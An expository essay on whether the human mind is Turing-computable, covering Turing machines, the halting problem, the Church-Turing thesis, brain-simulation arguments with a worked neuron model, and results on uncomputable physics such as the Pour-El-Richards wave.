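# Is the human mind Turing-computable? Simulating the brain's physics and the question of a mental level without formal rules

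## What it means for a mind to be Turing-computable

The human mind is Turing-computable if an ordinary computer program, given as much memory and time as it needs, could in principle reproduce what the mind does. One well-known argument for this is that the brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects, so a computer could simulate the brain, and with it everything the person says and does. The opposing argument is that people act on beliefs, meanings and reasons, and perhaps no set of exact rules captures how these lead to one another, even if such rules describe the brain's atoms.

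Both arguments use terms that have exact meanings in logic and looser ones in conversation, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

### Turing machines and computable functions

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), the British mathematician Alan Turing compared a person working out a number on paper to a simple machine. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it leaves in the square, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it goes into next. The machine's program is a finite table that lists all these moves.

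The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds two whole numbers. A number *n* is written on the tape as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so zero is a single 1. To add 3 and 4, the tape starts with four 1s, then a 0, then five 1s, and the machine starts in state A on the leftmost 1.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (never happens) | write 0, move right, go to B |
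| B | write 1, move right, go to C | leave it, move right, stay in B |
| C | leave it, move right, go to D | leave it, move left, stay in C |
| D | (never happens) | write 0, move right, stop |

In state A the machine erases the first 1. In state B it moves right to the 0 between the two rows and replaces it with a 1. In state C it returns to the left end, and in state D it erases one more 1 and stops. Eight 1s remain, which is how the tape represents 7. The same four lines add any two whole numbers.

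In mathematics, a function pairs every input with exactly one output, as addition pairs 3 and 4 with 7. A function is Turing-computable if some Turing machine can work out the output for any input in finitely many steps. The definition doesn't limit how much tape or time the machine uses, and some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. A mind could therefore be Turing-computable even if no one could build a machine to compute it.

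Turing also found a way to write any machine's table as a single number, and designed a universal machine that reads another machine's table from its tape and then does what that machine would do. A laptop is a universal machine with limited memory, so if memory and time are unlimited, some Turing machine can do a task exactly when some program can.

Computability is a property of functions, so to call a mind computable we have to specify a function. Let the input be a numerical description of a person's state at noon and of everything that reaches her senses in the following hour. Let the output be a numerical record of what she does and says in that hour, or a set of probabilities if chance plays a part. Her mind is Turing-computable in this behavioural sense if a single program gives the right output for every such input. This definition leaves open whether the program would think or feel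 anything.

### What no program can do

Some perfectly well-defined functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem: to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, called its impossibility a piece of programmers' folklore and recalled hearing a proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953. (Turing's 1936 paper dealt with a close relative, whether a machine will go on printing digits without end. The logician Martin Davis formulated the halting problem itself in the early 1950s.)

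For the proof, suppose that a program H solves the problem. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always correctly prints "halts" or "runs forever". We can then use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P would halt when given its own text as input. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops at once.

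When D runs on its own text, it stops only if H printed "runs forever" and loops only if H printed "halts", so H is wrong either way. Every candidate for H therefore fails on at least one case, so no program solves the halting problem.

Logicians call a family of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no single program answers all of them correctly. The term applies to the whole family, not to each question in it. Whether programs halt is undecidable in this sense, but any particular program either halts or doesn't, and it is often easy to prove which.

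A counting argument shows that most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers are uncomputable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be arranged in a list. But no list can contain all the functions. Given any list of functions *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, the function *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1 differs from *f*₁ at the number 1, from *f*₂ at the number 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. There are vastly more functions than programs, and computers can compute only "a tiny portion" of them, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*.

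We therefore cannot assume that brains, or anything else, are computable. But the count is no evidence that brains are uncomputable either. We can list finite descriptions just as we can list programs, so nearly all uncomputable functions are ones that nobody could even define. Physicists, however, can write down the laws that govern the matter in a brain.

### The Church-Turing thesis is about clerks

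When Turing wrote, a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote, and thousands of them worked for businesses, governments and research establishments. Turing wanted to know what such a person could work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions that the person's method must meet. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. If followed without error, it gives the result in finitely many steps. A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

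The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following a method of this kind. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim, also in 1936, using mathematical definitions that looked nothing like Turing's but picked out exactly the same functions. Much of the evidence for the thesis comes from that agreement and from the fact that no one has found a counterexample. Turing did not think the thesis could be strictly proved, since the arguments for it were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

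The Church-Turing thesis limits what a clerk can compute by following instructions. It leaves open whether a program could reproduce the behavior of the clerk's brain, or of a liver or a thunderstorm. Its last condition excludes insight, so nobody can use the thesis to show that insight is computable.

The American philosopher John Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that a computer can obviously simulate the brain, because by Church's thesis a computer can simulate anything that can be characterised precisely enough as a set of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the same argument from a later book of Searle's and replies that Church's and Turing's reasons for their thesis don't support claims about simulating physical systems. Such a claim, usually called the physical Church-Turing thesis, is separate, and whether it is true depends on the laws of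 physics. Searle may still be right that a computer can simulate a brain, but he needs a different premise. Philosophers call this kind of inference, from the original thesis to conclusions about the mind, the Church-Turing fallacy.

### Levels of description and supervenience

We can describe a woman choosing and ordering a meal in a restaurant at three levels. A physicist could describe the event as a vast number of particles moving under electrical forces. A neuroscientist could describe it as a pattern of neurons firing, ending in signals to the muscles of her mouth and throat. Her friend could say that she wanted something light, believed the fish was fresh, and so asked for the fish. This last description is at the mental level, where the terms are beliefs, wants, meanings and reasons.

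Most people who argue about computability agree that the mental level supervenes on the physical level, meaning that there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* quotes the philosopher David Lewis's summary of supervenience as "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort". If the woman had wanted the steak instead of the fish, something physical would have had to be different too. A perfect physical duplicate of her, in a duplicate restaurant, would also want the fish.

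The dependence usually runs one way only. Two diners can both decide on the fish while their neurons differ in countless details. The physical difference behind a mental difference need not lie inside the head. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this to a counterfeit dollar bill, which may match a real one in every mark of ink but isn't a dollar, because being a dollar depends on who printed it. Similarly, a person who sees a fish on the counter and a person who hallucinates one might be in exactly the same brain state, and the difference would then lie in what is on the counter.

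Supervenience links the mental and physical levels without explaining the link, and it does not imply that the mental level has exact rules of its own. A working pocket calculator has a level with such rules. The rules of arithmetic determine which digits it displays from the digits typed in, and they can be stated without mentioning transistors. A level is formalisable if finitely many exact rules, stated in that level's own terms, determine what happens there. Someone who accepts supervenience can consistently hold either that wants, beliefs and actions such as ordering fish form a formalisable level or that they do not.

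### Four questions

"Is the mind computable?" can now mean at least four things.

- (a) Can a program compute the brain's physical behaviour to a stated accuracy?
- (b) Is the mental level formalisable?
- (c) Would a running simulation of a brain have a mind?
- (d) Do computations explain the mind?

The first question includes accuracy because physical quantities such as voltages seem to vary continuously. A Turing machine can generate the digits of only some real numbers, so it would be unreasonable to require an exact match.

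Answering one question does not necessarily answer the next. A program that tracked every ion in the woman's brain and correctly predicted that she would say "the fish, please" would settle (a), at least for her and that evening. But its rules would describe charge and distance, not hunger or freshness, so (b) would still be open.

Searle separated similar questions, answering yes to (a) and no to (c). He held that a computer can simulate a brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. But he argued that running the right program is not enough for having a mind, because a program is defined purely by the form of its symbols, while thoughts have content. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers (2012) rejects that conclusion and defends "yes" to both (c) and (d). He still states them as two separate theses: that the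 right computational structure suffices for a mind, and that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition.

The difference between (a) and (d) is the easiest to overlook, and a planet's orbit illustrates it. A program can predict the orbit from the planet's initial position **r**, measured from the Sun, and its velocity **v**. Newton's law of gravitation gives the acceleration, **a** = −*GM***r**/|**r**|³, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the Sun's mass. For each short time step Δ*t*, such as an hour, the program calculates **a**, adds **a**Δ*t* to the velocity, then adds the new velocity times Δ*t* to the position. For a given stretch of time, shorter steps bring the result closer to the true solution of Newton's equation, so the answer to (a) is yes for a planet and a star.

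But the planet orbits because the Sun's gravity keeps bending a path that would otherwise be straight, not because the planet works through this procedure. It has no record of its position and does no multiplication. A calculator, by contrast, shows 7 after the keys 3, + and 4 because its circuits carry out a procedure for addition. In *Computational Modeling vs. Computational Explanation*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2004) draws this distinction between modeling and explanation. A program can model a system whether or not computation explains what the system does.

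Campbell and Yang argue in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* that the solar system does compute. They defend a simple account on which a physical system computes a function if its states can be read as inputs and outputs so that, whatever input state it were put into, it would reliably end up in the matching output state. The solar system meets this condition because it would evolve as the laws of motion require from any arrangement of its bodies. Campbell and Yang accept that, on this account, every deterministic physical system computes something and computational explanation becomes a kind of ordinary causal explanation.

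On that account the planet can be said to compute its orbit, but this adds nothing to the explanation by gravity. Chalmers, who also thinks that every physical system implements some computation, shows what more (d) would need. A stomach implements some computation while it digests, but a desktop computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. The claim about minds is that they differ from stomachs in this respect, and that a system thinks *because* it implements a certain computation. A program that predicted every movement of a brain as accurately as astronomers predict the motion of Mars would not prove that claim.

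## The argument from simulating the brain's physics

Nobody has written a program that predicts every movement of a brain. The case that such a program exists rests instead on general claims about physics and about how much detail behaviour depends on:

1. The physics of a person's brain, body and surroundings fixes what she does, or fixes how probable each of her possible actions is.
2. A program can compute that physics to any accuracy we choose.
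3. Some finite accuracy preserves everything that matters to her behaviour.
4. So some program reproduces her behaviour.

Premise 1 includes the body and surroundings because the woman in the restaurant speaks with her throat and answers a waiter. The premise is stronger than supervenience, because someone could accept that every mental difference comes with a physical difference and still think that matter inside a living brain moves in ways the ordinary laws of physics don't cover.

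In premise 2, the program takes the required accuracy as an input. We give it a tolerance, say a thousandth of a millivolt, and as precise a description of the starting state as it needs, and it returns voltages that are wrong by less than the tolerance. Smaller tolerances require more time and memory, but the same program must work for all of them.

That would still not give us her behaviour if her choice between the fish and the steak could depend on differences smaller than any tolerance. Premise 3 rules this out. If all three premises are true, the program in the conclusion can set a fine enough tolerance, compute the physics, and read off her words and movements.

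### One neuron, worked by hand

A single neuron shows what computing to a chosen accuracy involves. A resting neuron has a voltage across its membrane, here −70 millivolts (mV). Incoming current raises the voltage, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels on to other cells. In a standard simplified model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the membrane stores charge like a capacitor and slowly leaks it. The online textbook Neuronal Dynamics, in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, derives the model's equation from Ohm's law and the conservation of current:

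τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>) + *RI*

Here *V* is the voltage, *V*<sub>rest</sub> its resting value, *I* the incoming current and *R* the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ measures how slowly the voltage responds. When *V* reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage.

Let the threshold be −50 mV and the time constant 20 milliseconds (ms), and at time zero switch on a steady current for which *RI* is 30 mV. The exact solution, with *t* in milliseconds, is

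*V*(*t*) = −70 + 30(1 − e<sup>−*t*/20</sup>)

Setting *V* to −50 gives e<sup>−*t*/20</sup> = 1/3, so the neuron fires at *t* = 20 ln 3, which is about 21.97 ms.

Billions of connected neurons have no such formula, so a program has to simulate them in small steps, as it did with the planet's orbit. Neuromatch, which teaches computational neuroscience online, has students program this neuron with the simplest such procedure, the Euler method. At each step the program calculates how fast the voltage is rising and lets it rise at that rate until the next step. At the start the rate is 30/20, or 1.5 mV per millisecond, so a step of 5 ms takes the voltage from −70 to −62.5 mV. The rate is then 22.5/20, or 1.125 mV per millisecond, and the next step takes the voltage to −56.875 mV.

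| Time (ms) | Voltage with 5 ms steps (mV) | Exact voltage (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70.00 | −70.00 |
| 5 | −62.50 | −63.36 |
| 10 | −56.88 | −58.20 |
| 15 | −52.66 | −54.17 |
| 20 | −49.49 (spike) | −51.04 |

The simulated spike comes at 20 ms, almost 2 ms early, because the simulated voltage rises at a constant rate during each step, while the true rise slows down. With steps of 1 ms, the voltage is −50.22 mV after 21 steps and −49.71 mV after 22, so the program reports a spike at 22 ms. The simulated voltage still climbs slightly too fast, but rounding up to a whole step happens to cancel most of the error, so the reported time is within 0.03 ms of the true one.

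For this neuron, with steps of 5 ms or less, the error in the firing time is always smaller than one step. Steps of a microsecond therefore give the firing time to within a microsecond.

How short the steps should be depends on what we want to know. Steps of 5 ms are short enough to find out whether the neuron fires within 30 ms. But if the current stays on and the voltage returns to −70 mV after every spike, the exact solution has 45 spikes in the first second. The simulation with 1 ms steps also has 45, but the one with 5 ms steps has 50.

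Cases where *RI* is close to 20 mV are harder. At exactly 20 mV, the voltage creeps towards −50 mV but never reaches it. At 20.001 mV, the neuron fires after about 198 ms. A thousandth of a millivolt can therefore decide whether the neuron fires, and the margin is smaller still for drives even closer to 20 mV, so no fixed accuracy is enough for every possible drive. Premise 3 therefore has to be a claim about how brains actually work, namely that what people do rarely depends on such near-ties or that, when it does, either outcome is something the person might well have done.

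Shorter steps also can't correct errors in the model itself. The model in Neuronal Dynamics leaves out the shape of the spike. Neuromatch notes that the model simply adds up its inputs, and that its voltage changes much more slowly near the threshold than a real neuron's does. A program could solve the equation to a hundred decimal places and still get a real neuron's firing time wrong. Premise 2 is about the brain's actual physics, so its defenders need a computable description of that physics, however detailed.

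### Turing's two versions

Turing (1950) raised the problem of accuracy himself in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine (one that jumps between clearly separate states). A small error in estimating the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse, so one might conclude that no digital computer could mimic a nervous system.

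Turing replied with the example of a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which did some kinds of calculation and in some models typed out its answers. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would type when asked for the value of π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Someone who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

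This was a good reply for Turing's purpose of asking whether a computer could pass for a human being in a typed conversation. But it lowers the standard, because the computer only has to give an answer that the analyser might have given, even if the analyser would have given a different one on that occasion. In the restaurant, such a program would produce a believable order without predicting what this woman will order tonight. The program also needs the right probabilities, which are given in Turing's example but have to come from the physics in the simulation argument.

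Turing made the simulation argument in his 1951 BBC radio lecture, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He argued that digital computers are universal machines, so if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

Turing then listed assumptions that people could reasonably challenge. The machine to be imitated must be more like a calculator than a bulldozer, since calculation cannot move earth. The computer must be fast enough and have enough storage, probably at least a hundred times as much as the Manchester computer of the day. By Turing's figure for that machine, this comes to about two megabytes. And the brain's behaviour must be "in principle predictable by calculation". Turing admitted that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and mentioned the physicist Sir Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum indeterminacy makes such a prediction impossible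 even in theory.

Turing didn't answer Eddington directly, but later in the lecture he suggested that a computer could appear to have free will if its behaviour depended on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. This points to an answer. If quantum physics fixes only the probabilities of what a brain will do, a program can compute those probabilities and use a random source to select an outcome. Eddington's doubt is then a reason not to expect exact predictions of single choices, but it isn't an objection to the argument above, because premise 1 allows for probabilities.

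At one point Turing claimed more than this. He said that if some machine can be described as a brain, then a computer programmed to imitate it "will also be a brain". In the next sentence he claimed only that the computer would "behave like a brain". The premises support the claim about behaviour, but they don't settle whether a simulated brain would be a brain or have a mind.

### Hofstadter's and Chalmers's versions

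The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), presented several claims under the name of the Church-Turing thesis. According to the "microscopic" version, a program can calculate the behaviour of any component of a living being, typically a cell, to any desired accuracy, given a precise enough description of the component's internal state and local surroundings. According to the "reductionist's" version, all brain processes derive from a computable substrate. The microscopic version is premise 2 applied to living cells. The reductionist's version adds something close to premise 1, that whatever happens in a brain comes from what its parts do.

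A program can extend the simulation from single cells to a whole brain by treating each neuron's spikes as part of the surroundings of the neurons they reach, and advancing all the cells together one step at a time. Errors also spread through these connections, so the program may have to compute each cell far more accurately than it would for a cell on its own.

Despite the name, neither claim follows from the original Church-Turing thesis. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, points out that neither Church nor Turing asserted that Turing machines can compute everything that machines can. Hofstadter's two versions also leave open his separate question of whether a program could reproduce the mind's top level without simulating the brain's cells.

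In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned the argument into a forecast. He argued that the human brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it within centuries, and that if we do emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level. By emulating a brain, he meant simulating its internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour.

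Chalmers supports the claim that the brain is a machine by pointing out that every organ of the body appears to consist of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. The claim that we could emulate the brain rests partly on a version of premise 2, that a simulation can follow microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and partly on the steady progress of biology and computing. Chalmers asks only that the emulation match approximate patterns of behaviour, so he needs less from premise 3 than someone who wants to predict a particular order in a particular restaurant.

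The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. In that case the forecast about artificial intelligence could still hold, but if Penrose is right, the mind is not Turing-computable.

Chalmers thinks that perhaps the most important remaining objection is that the brain is not a mechanical system, because a non-physical mind affects what it does. He sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled, and he adds that we might be able to emulate even a non-physical process. If a non-physical mind made its decisions by computable rules, a program could reproduce them as well as it could reproduce physics. So the person's behaviour could still be computable even if premise 1 were false.

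### Which premise each objection disputes

Chalmers sorts the argument's critics by the step they reject, and the same can be done with the premises here.

| Objection | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| A non-physical mind moves the brain, or the whole brain has powers that don't follow from its parts | Premise 1, that physics fixes behaviour |
| The brain uses physical processes that no Turing machine can compute | Premise 2, that physics is computable |
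| Tiny differences in the brain can grow into different actions | Premise 3, that some finite accuracy is enough |
| Human mathematicians can see truths that no program could establish | The conclusion, so at least one premise would have to be false |
| Nobody could obtain the equations or the measurements | Only the stronger claim that we could build the simulation |
| No program can answer every question about what such a system will eventually do | Only the stronger claim that we could answer all such questions |
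| Human conduct follows no formal rules, or mental descriptions don't line up with physical ones | Only the claim that the mental level is formalisable |
| A simulation would not understand or feel anything | Only the claim that a simulated brain has a mind |
| Being able to simulate the mind doesn't make it a computation | Only the claim that computation explains the mind |

The conclusion would stand even if the last five objections were all correct. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of artificial intelligence, for example, accepted that a computer could in principle solve the equations of the nervous system, but denied that this would supply formal rules for human conduct. Chalmers nonetheless counts him among those who think no computational machine could emulate human thought.

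Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, doesn't dispute the premises either. He objects to the Church–Turing fallacy, which is to infer a theory of the mind from a thesis about what clerks can compute.

### A finite life fits in a finite table

A much shorter argument leads to nearly the same conclusion and needs hardly any physics. A human life is finite. Suppose that the senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs at each moment, and that we record speech and movement to a finite precision. Then there are only finitely many possible histories of input. For each history, we can write down what the person would do, or a rounded probability for each thing she might do, which gives us a finite table. A program that looks up the answers in this table reproduces her behaviour, so her behaviour is Turing-computable.

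Turing used a small table of this kind to describe a machine with a wheel and a lamp. The wheel makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still, and the lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. Six entries give the next position for each combination of position and lever setting, and three more give the state of the lamp. Anyone with the table can predict everything this machine will do.

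A table for a person would be far too large to build. Even if she received only one yes-or-no signal per second for eighty years, there would be about 10<sup>760,000,000</sup> possible histories. But the definition of computability sets no limit on size, so the table's size does not affect the argument.

In the 1950s James Culbertson made a similar claim about robots. He thought that one could build a robot to meet any specification of inputs and outputs, given enough small cells to connect its receptors to its effectors and enough time to put them together. This included a robot that behaved just like John Jones or Henry Smith. Dreyfus objected that nobody had made clear what a human being's inputs and outputs are supposed to be.

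Even if someone did make that clear, the table's computability would show little, because every finite table is computable no matter what produced it. For example, no program solves the halting problem for all programs. But only finitely many programs are shorter than a million characters, so some finite table correctly lists which of them halt when run on their own text. A program that contains this table gives the right answer for all of them, although we have no general method for finding the right table.

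Suppose a woman could tell by magic whether any program halts. In eighty years she could read and answer only finitely many questions, so a finite table could reproduce her behaviour too. She would therefore count as computable under the finite-table argument, even though she has an ability that no Turing machine has. This means we can't use the argument to determine whether ordinary people have such abilities.

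Premise 2 of the simulation argument is a stronger claim, because it requires one program that works at every tolerance, and there is no smallest tolerance. A table works for only one level of detail and one length of life, so finer detail or an extra year requires another table. Computable laws of physics would be a fixed set of rules that applied to any brain, for any length of time, at any accuracy. That claim could turn out to be false. If the woman's gift came from the physics of her brain, and she could keep using it without limit, no program could compute that physics.

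### A program exists

The conclusion of the simulation argument is an existence claim. It is true if at least one finite string of symbols is a program that reproduces the person's behaviour, even if nobody ever writes it. Someone would need the right equations to write the program, and would also need fine enough measurements of a particular person's brain to run it for her. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of the brain, but a program can exist even if nobody can find it.

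Turing made the same distinction in *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island. The writer doesn't have enough paper and wouldn't know what to write. He thought the wisest objection to the phrase "electronic brain" was that nobody yet knew how to write such a program.

A person who had the program also might not understand it. Turing pointed out that when we plant a seed, "the plant comes up whether one understands or not," and that we can likewise give a machine its instructions without seeing how they lead to what it does.

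## Whether the brain's physics can be computed accurately enough

If nobody has to find or understand the program, whether it exists depends only on the physics. Premise 2 of the simulation argument requires that a program can compute the physics of a brain, a body and their surroundings to any accuracy we choose. Premise 3 requires that some finite accuracy is enough to reproduce behaviour.

### The bold thesis and the modest thesis

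Premise 2 is a special case of the physical Church-Turing thesis. *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini 2011) distinguishes a bold form of the thesis from a modest one. The bold form holds that a Turing machine can compute every physical process. The modest form holds only that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system computes. Piccinini counts a process as computing a function only if a finite observer could use it to obtain the values she wants.

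The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the requirements for this kind of use. The observer must be able to choose the input, read the output without error and repeat the process. She must also be able to say, without referring to the device itself, which function it computes. Someone must be able to build the device, and it must not break down before it finishes.

There is good evidence for the modest thesis, since every computer built so far computes only Turing-computable functions. But it could be true even if premise 2 were false. Suppose that some chemical process in neurons followed an uncomputable law, and that nobody could set its starting state or read its result precisely. The modest thesis would still hold, because nobody could use the process as a computer, but no program could compute what the neurons did.

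The simulation argument therefore depends on something closer to the bold thesis, but that thesis is too strong if it requires exact results. Most real numbers are uncomputable, so an object that moves from one place to another almost certainly goes from one uncomputable position to another. A more useful version is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy we specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis and describes it as an open question. Premise 2 requires it only for people and their surroundings, so the premise could be true even if some other physical system were uncomputable.

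### Discrete machines and quantum computers

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy proved a version of the thesis for deterministic machines that change in separate steps. He assumed that a machine's parts have a minimum size, that signals have a maximum speed, that the basic parts come in a limited number of types, and that each part's next state depends only on its immediate surroundings.

In outline, the assumptions are that during one step a signal can reach a part only from a limited distance, and that only finitely many parts fit within that distance. A part can therefore have only finitely many kinds of surroundings, so a finite table can list what happens in each. A program can apply the table to every part, one step after another.

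Gandy's theorem doesn't cover continuous systems, as Gandy himself said, and the voltages in a brain seem to vary continuously.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that some universal machine, "operating by finite means", can perfectly simulate every finite system that could physically exist, including continuous systems. He counts a simulation as perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it statistically from the real system.

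A Turing machine doesn't satisfy this principle in classical physics, because a classical system has far more possible starting states, which form a continuous range, than a Turing machine has possible finite inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists know, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system.

Deutsch's quantum computer computes exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine. The state of a quantum computer with *n* quantum bits is a list of 2<sup>*n*</sup> complex numbers, called amplitudes, which determine the probability of each result. An ordinary program can store this list and update it by arithmetic, to as many digits as it needs. With 300 quantum bits, there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe. The ordinary program may therefore be too slow to be practical, and a quantum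 computer can do some tasks much faster than any known ordinary method. But computability sets no limit on time or memory, so if the brain turned out to be a quantum computer of the standard kind, the mind would still be Turing-computable.

Deutsch regarded the principle as an empirical claim, because logic does not rule out a physical device that computes a function that no Turing machine can compute. A theory might predict that a certain device can identify which programs halt. An experiment could refute the theory by running a program that the device had marked as endless, if the program then stopped. The general rules of quantum theory permit a process that flips a quantum bit if and only if a given program halts, although no known force of nature produces one. Penrose, relying mainly on Gödel's theorem, expects that a future physics of the brain will be uncomputable.

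### Quantities with endless digits

The leaky neuron from the simulation argument is electrically a resistor and a capacitor. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (Boche and Pohl, 2022) uses this circuit to explain what it means to compute a continuous quantity.

Switch off the neuron's input current, and its voltage falls back towards the resting value. After a time *t*, the fraction of the original difference that remains is e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>. Whenever *t*/τ is a positive fraction, the digits of this number never end or repeat, so no Turing machine can write it out exactly in finitely many steps. It can, however, find a value within any tolerance we set. At *t* = τ, for example,

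e<sup>−1</sup> = 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24 − 1/120 + 1/720 − …

The terms alternate in sign and get smaller, so the error is less than the first term left out. If the tolerance is 0.001, the program can stop at 1/720, because the next term is 1/5040. The result is then 0.36806, and the true value is about 0.36788. Three more terms bring the error below a millionth.

A function of a continuous quantity *x* is computable if a single program can calculate its value to within 10<sup>−*n*</sup> for every *n*. The program can read as many decimal places of *x* as it needs, but it must finish in finitely many steps. *x* itself can be an uncomputable number, because the program only ever reads finitely many of its digits. So the fact that most voltages and positions are uncomputable numbers doesn't refute premise 2.

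This definition works only if small enough changes in *x* make small changes in the answer, which is a problem for yes-or-no decisions. As Boche and Pohl point out, no program can tell for every computable number whether it is negative, zero or positive. If the digits so far are 0.000000, a later one might still not be zero. The same problem arises for a neuron that fires when its voltage reaches exactly −50 mV, if the voltage peaks right at that threshold. Random disturbances remove the difficulty because they make the probability of firing change smoothly with the input current, and a program can compute such a probability.

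### A computable wave with an uncomputable future

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the trouble can arise without any yes-or-no decision. They studied the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions,

∂²*u*/∂*t*² = ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + ∂²*u*/∂*y*² + ∂²*u*/∂*z*²,

which describes sound, for instance, if we choose units in which the speed of sound is 1. They found a starting wave whose height *u* is computable everywhere, but which evolves into a wave whose height is not.

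A simplified version of their construction uses a wave that starts at rest, with height *f*(*r*) at distance *r* from a central point. The height at the centre at time *t* is then *f*(*t*) + *t* *f*′(*t*), where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The height at the centre at time 1 therefore depends on both the height and the slope of the starting wave at distance 1.

A ripple can be very low and still be steep. The ripple 0.001 sin(1000(*r* − 1)) never rises above 0.001, but its slope at *r* = 1 is 1. If we add it to the starting wave, the height at the centre at time 1 changes by 1, a thousand times the ripple's height.

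Now number all computer programs. By running more and more of them for longer and longer, we can produce a list *a*(1), *a*(2), *a*(3) and so on of the numbers of all the programs that halt. Each number appears once, but we can never be sure that a missing number won't turn up later. For each number on the list, add a ripple to the starting wave, so that near *r* = 1 it is

*f*(*r*) = Σ 2<sup>−*a*(*k*)</sup> sin(10<sup>*k*</sup>(*r* − 1)) / 10<sup>*k*</sup>, for *k* = 1, 2, 3, …

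The initial height of this wave is computable, because the later ripples are so low that about *n* of them are enough for *n* decimal places. But at *r* = 1 the initial height is 0 and the slope is the sum of the numbers 2<sup>−*a*(*k*)</sup>. The *n*th binary digit of this sum is 1 exactly when program number *n* halts. At time 1 the height at the centre equals the sum, so a program that could compute that height would solve the halting problem.

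Pour-El and Ning Zhong published a stronger version in 1997, in which the wave is uncomputable in the neighbourhood of every point of a chosen region. According to *On Measurement and Computation* (2011), they also built their starting wave from a sum of this form. The problem doesn't arise on a string, which has only one dimension. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) gives the solution for that case. If the string starts at rest, the solution is (*f*(*x* + *t*) + *f*(*x* − *t*))/2, which doesn't involve slopes.

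The computer scientist Klaus Weihrauch thought it very unlikely that anyone could use the three-dimensional wave to build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. In *non-computable waves*, Weihrauch (2000) points out that the starting wave has to meet infinitely many conditions, while an experimenter can guarantee only finitely many. If she tried a series of waves whose heights matched the required wave more and more closely, their later states might not converge, because the errors in their slopes might not shrink. If she matched the slopes too, the later states would approach the uncomputable wave, but no program could compute the slopes she needed.

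The result also depends on what counts as a close match, which mathematicians specify by choosing a norm, a measure of the size of a wave or of an error. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* presents a general theorem of Pour-El and Richards. In a broad class of processes, the ones that turn every computable state into a computable state are exactly the bounded ones, which can magnify the size of a state by no more than a fixed factor.

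The wave equation isn't bounded if size means greatest height, because ripples can be as low as we like and still have a slope of 1. It conserves energy, which depends on slopes and speeds, so it is bounded if size means energy. In *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, Weihrauch and Zhong (1999) proved that a program can compute the later wave if it has the starting slopes as well as the starting heights. They proved a similar result for Sobolev norms, which take slopes into account.

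Whether such starting waves are physically possible is an open question, but they are not a plausible source of uncomputable behaviour in brains. If one unit of distance is ten centimetres, the tenth ripple in the formula is narrower than an atom, so no sound wave in brain tissue could have the required shape. The leaky neuron's equation is also bounded between spikes, even when size is measured by greatest height. If the input current is wrong by at most ε, the voltage is wrong by at most *R*ε, because the membrane averages its input rather than responding to its slope.

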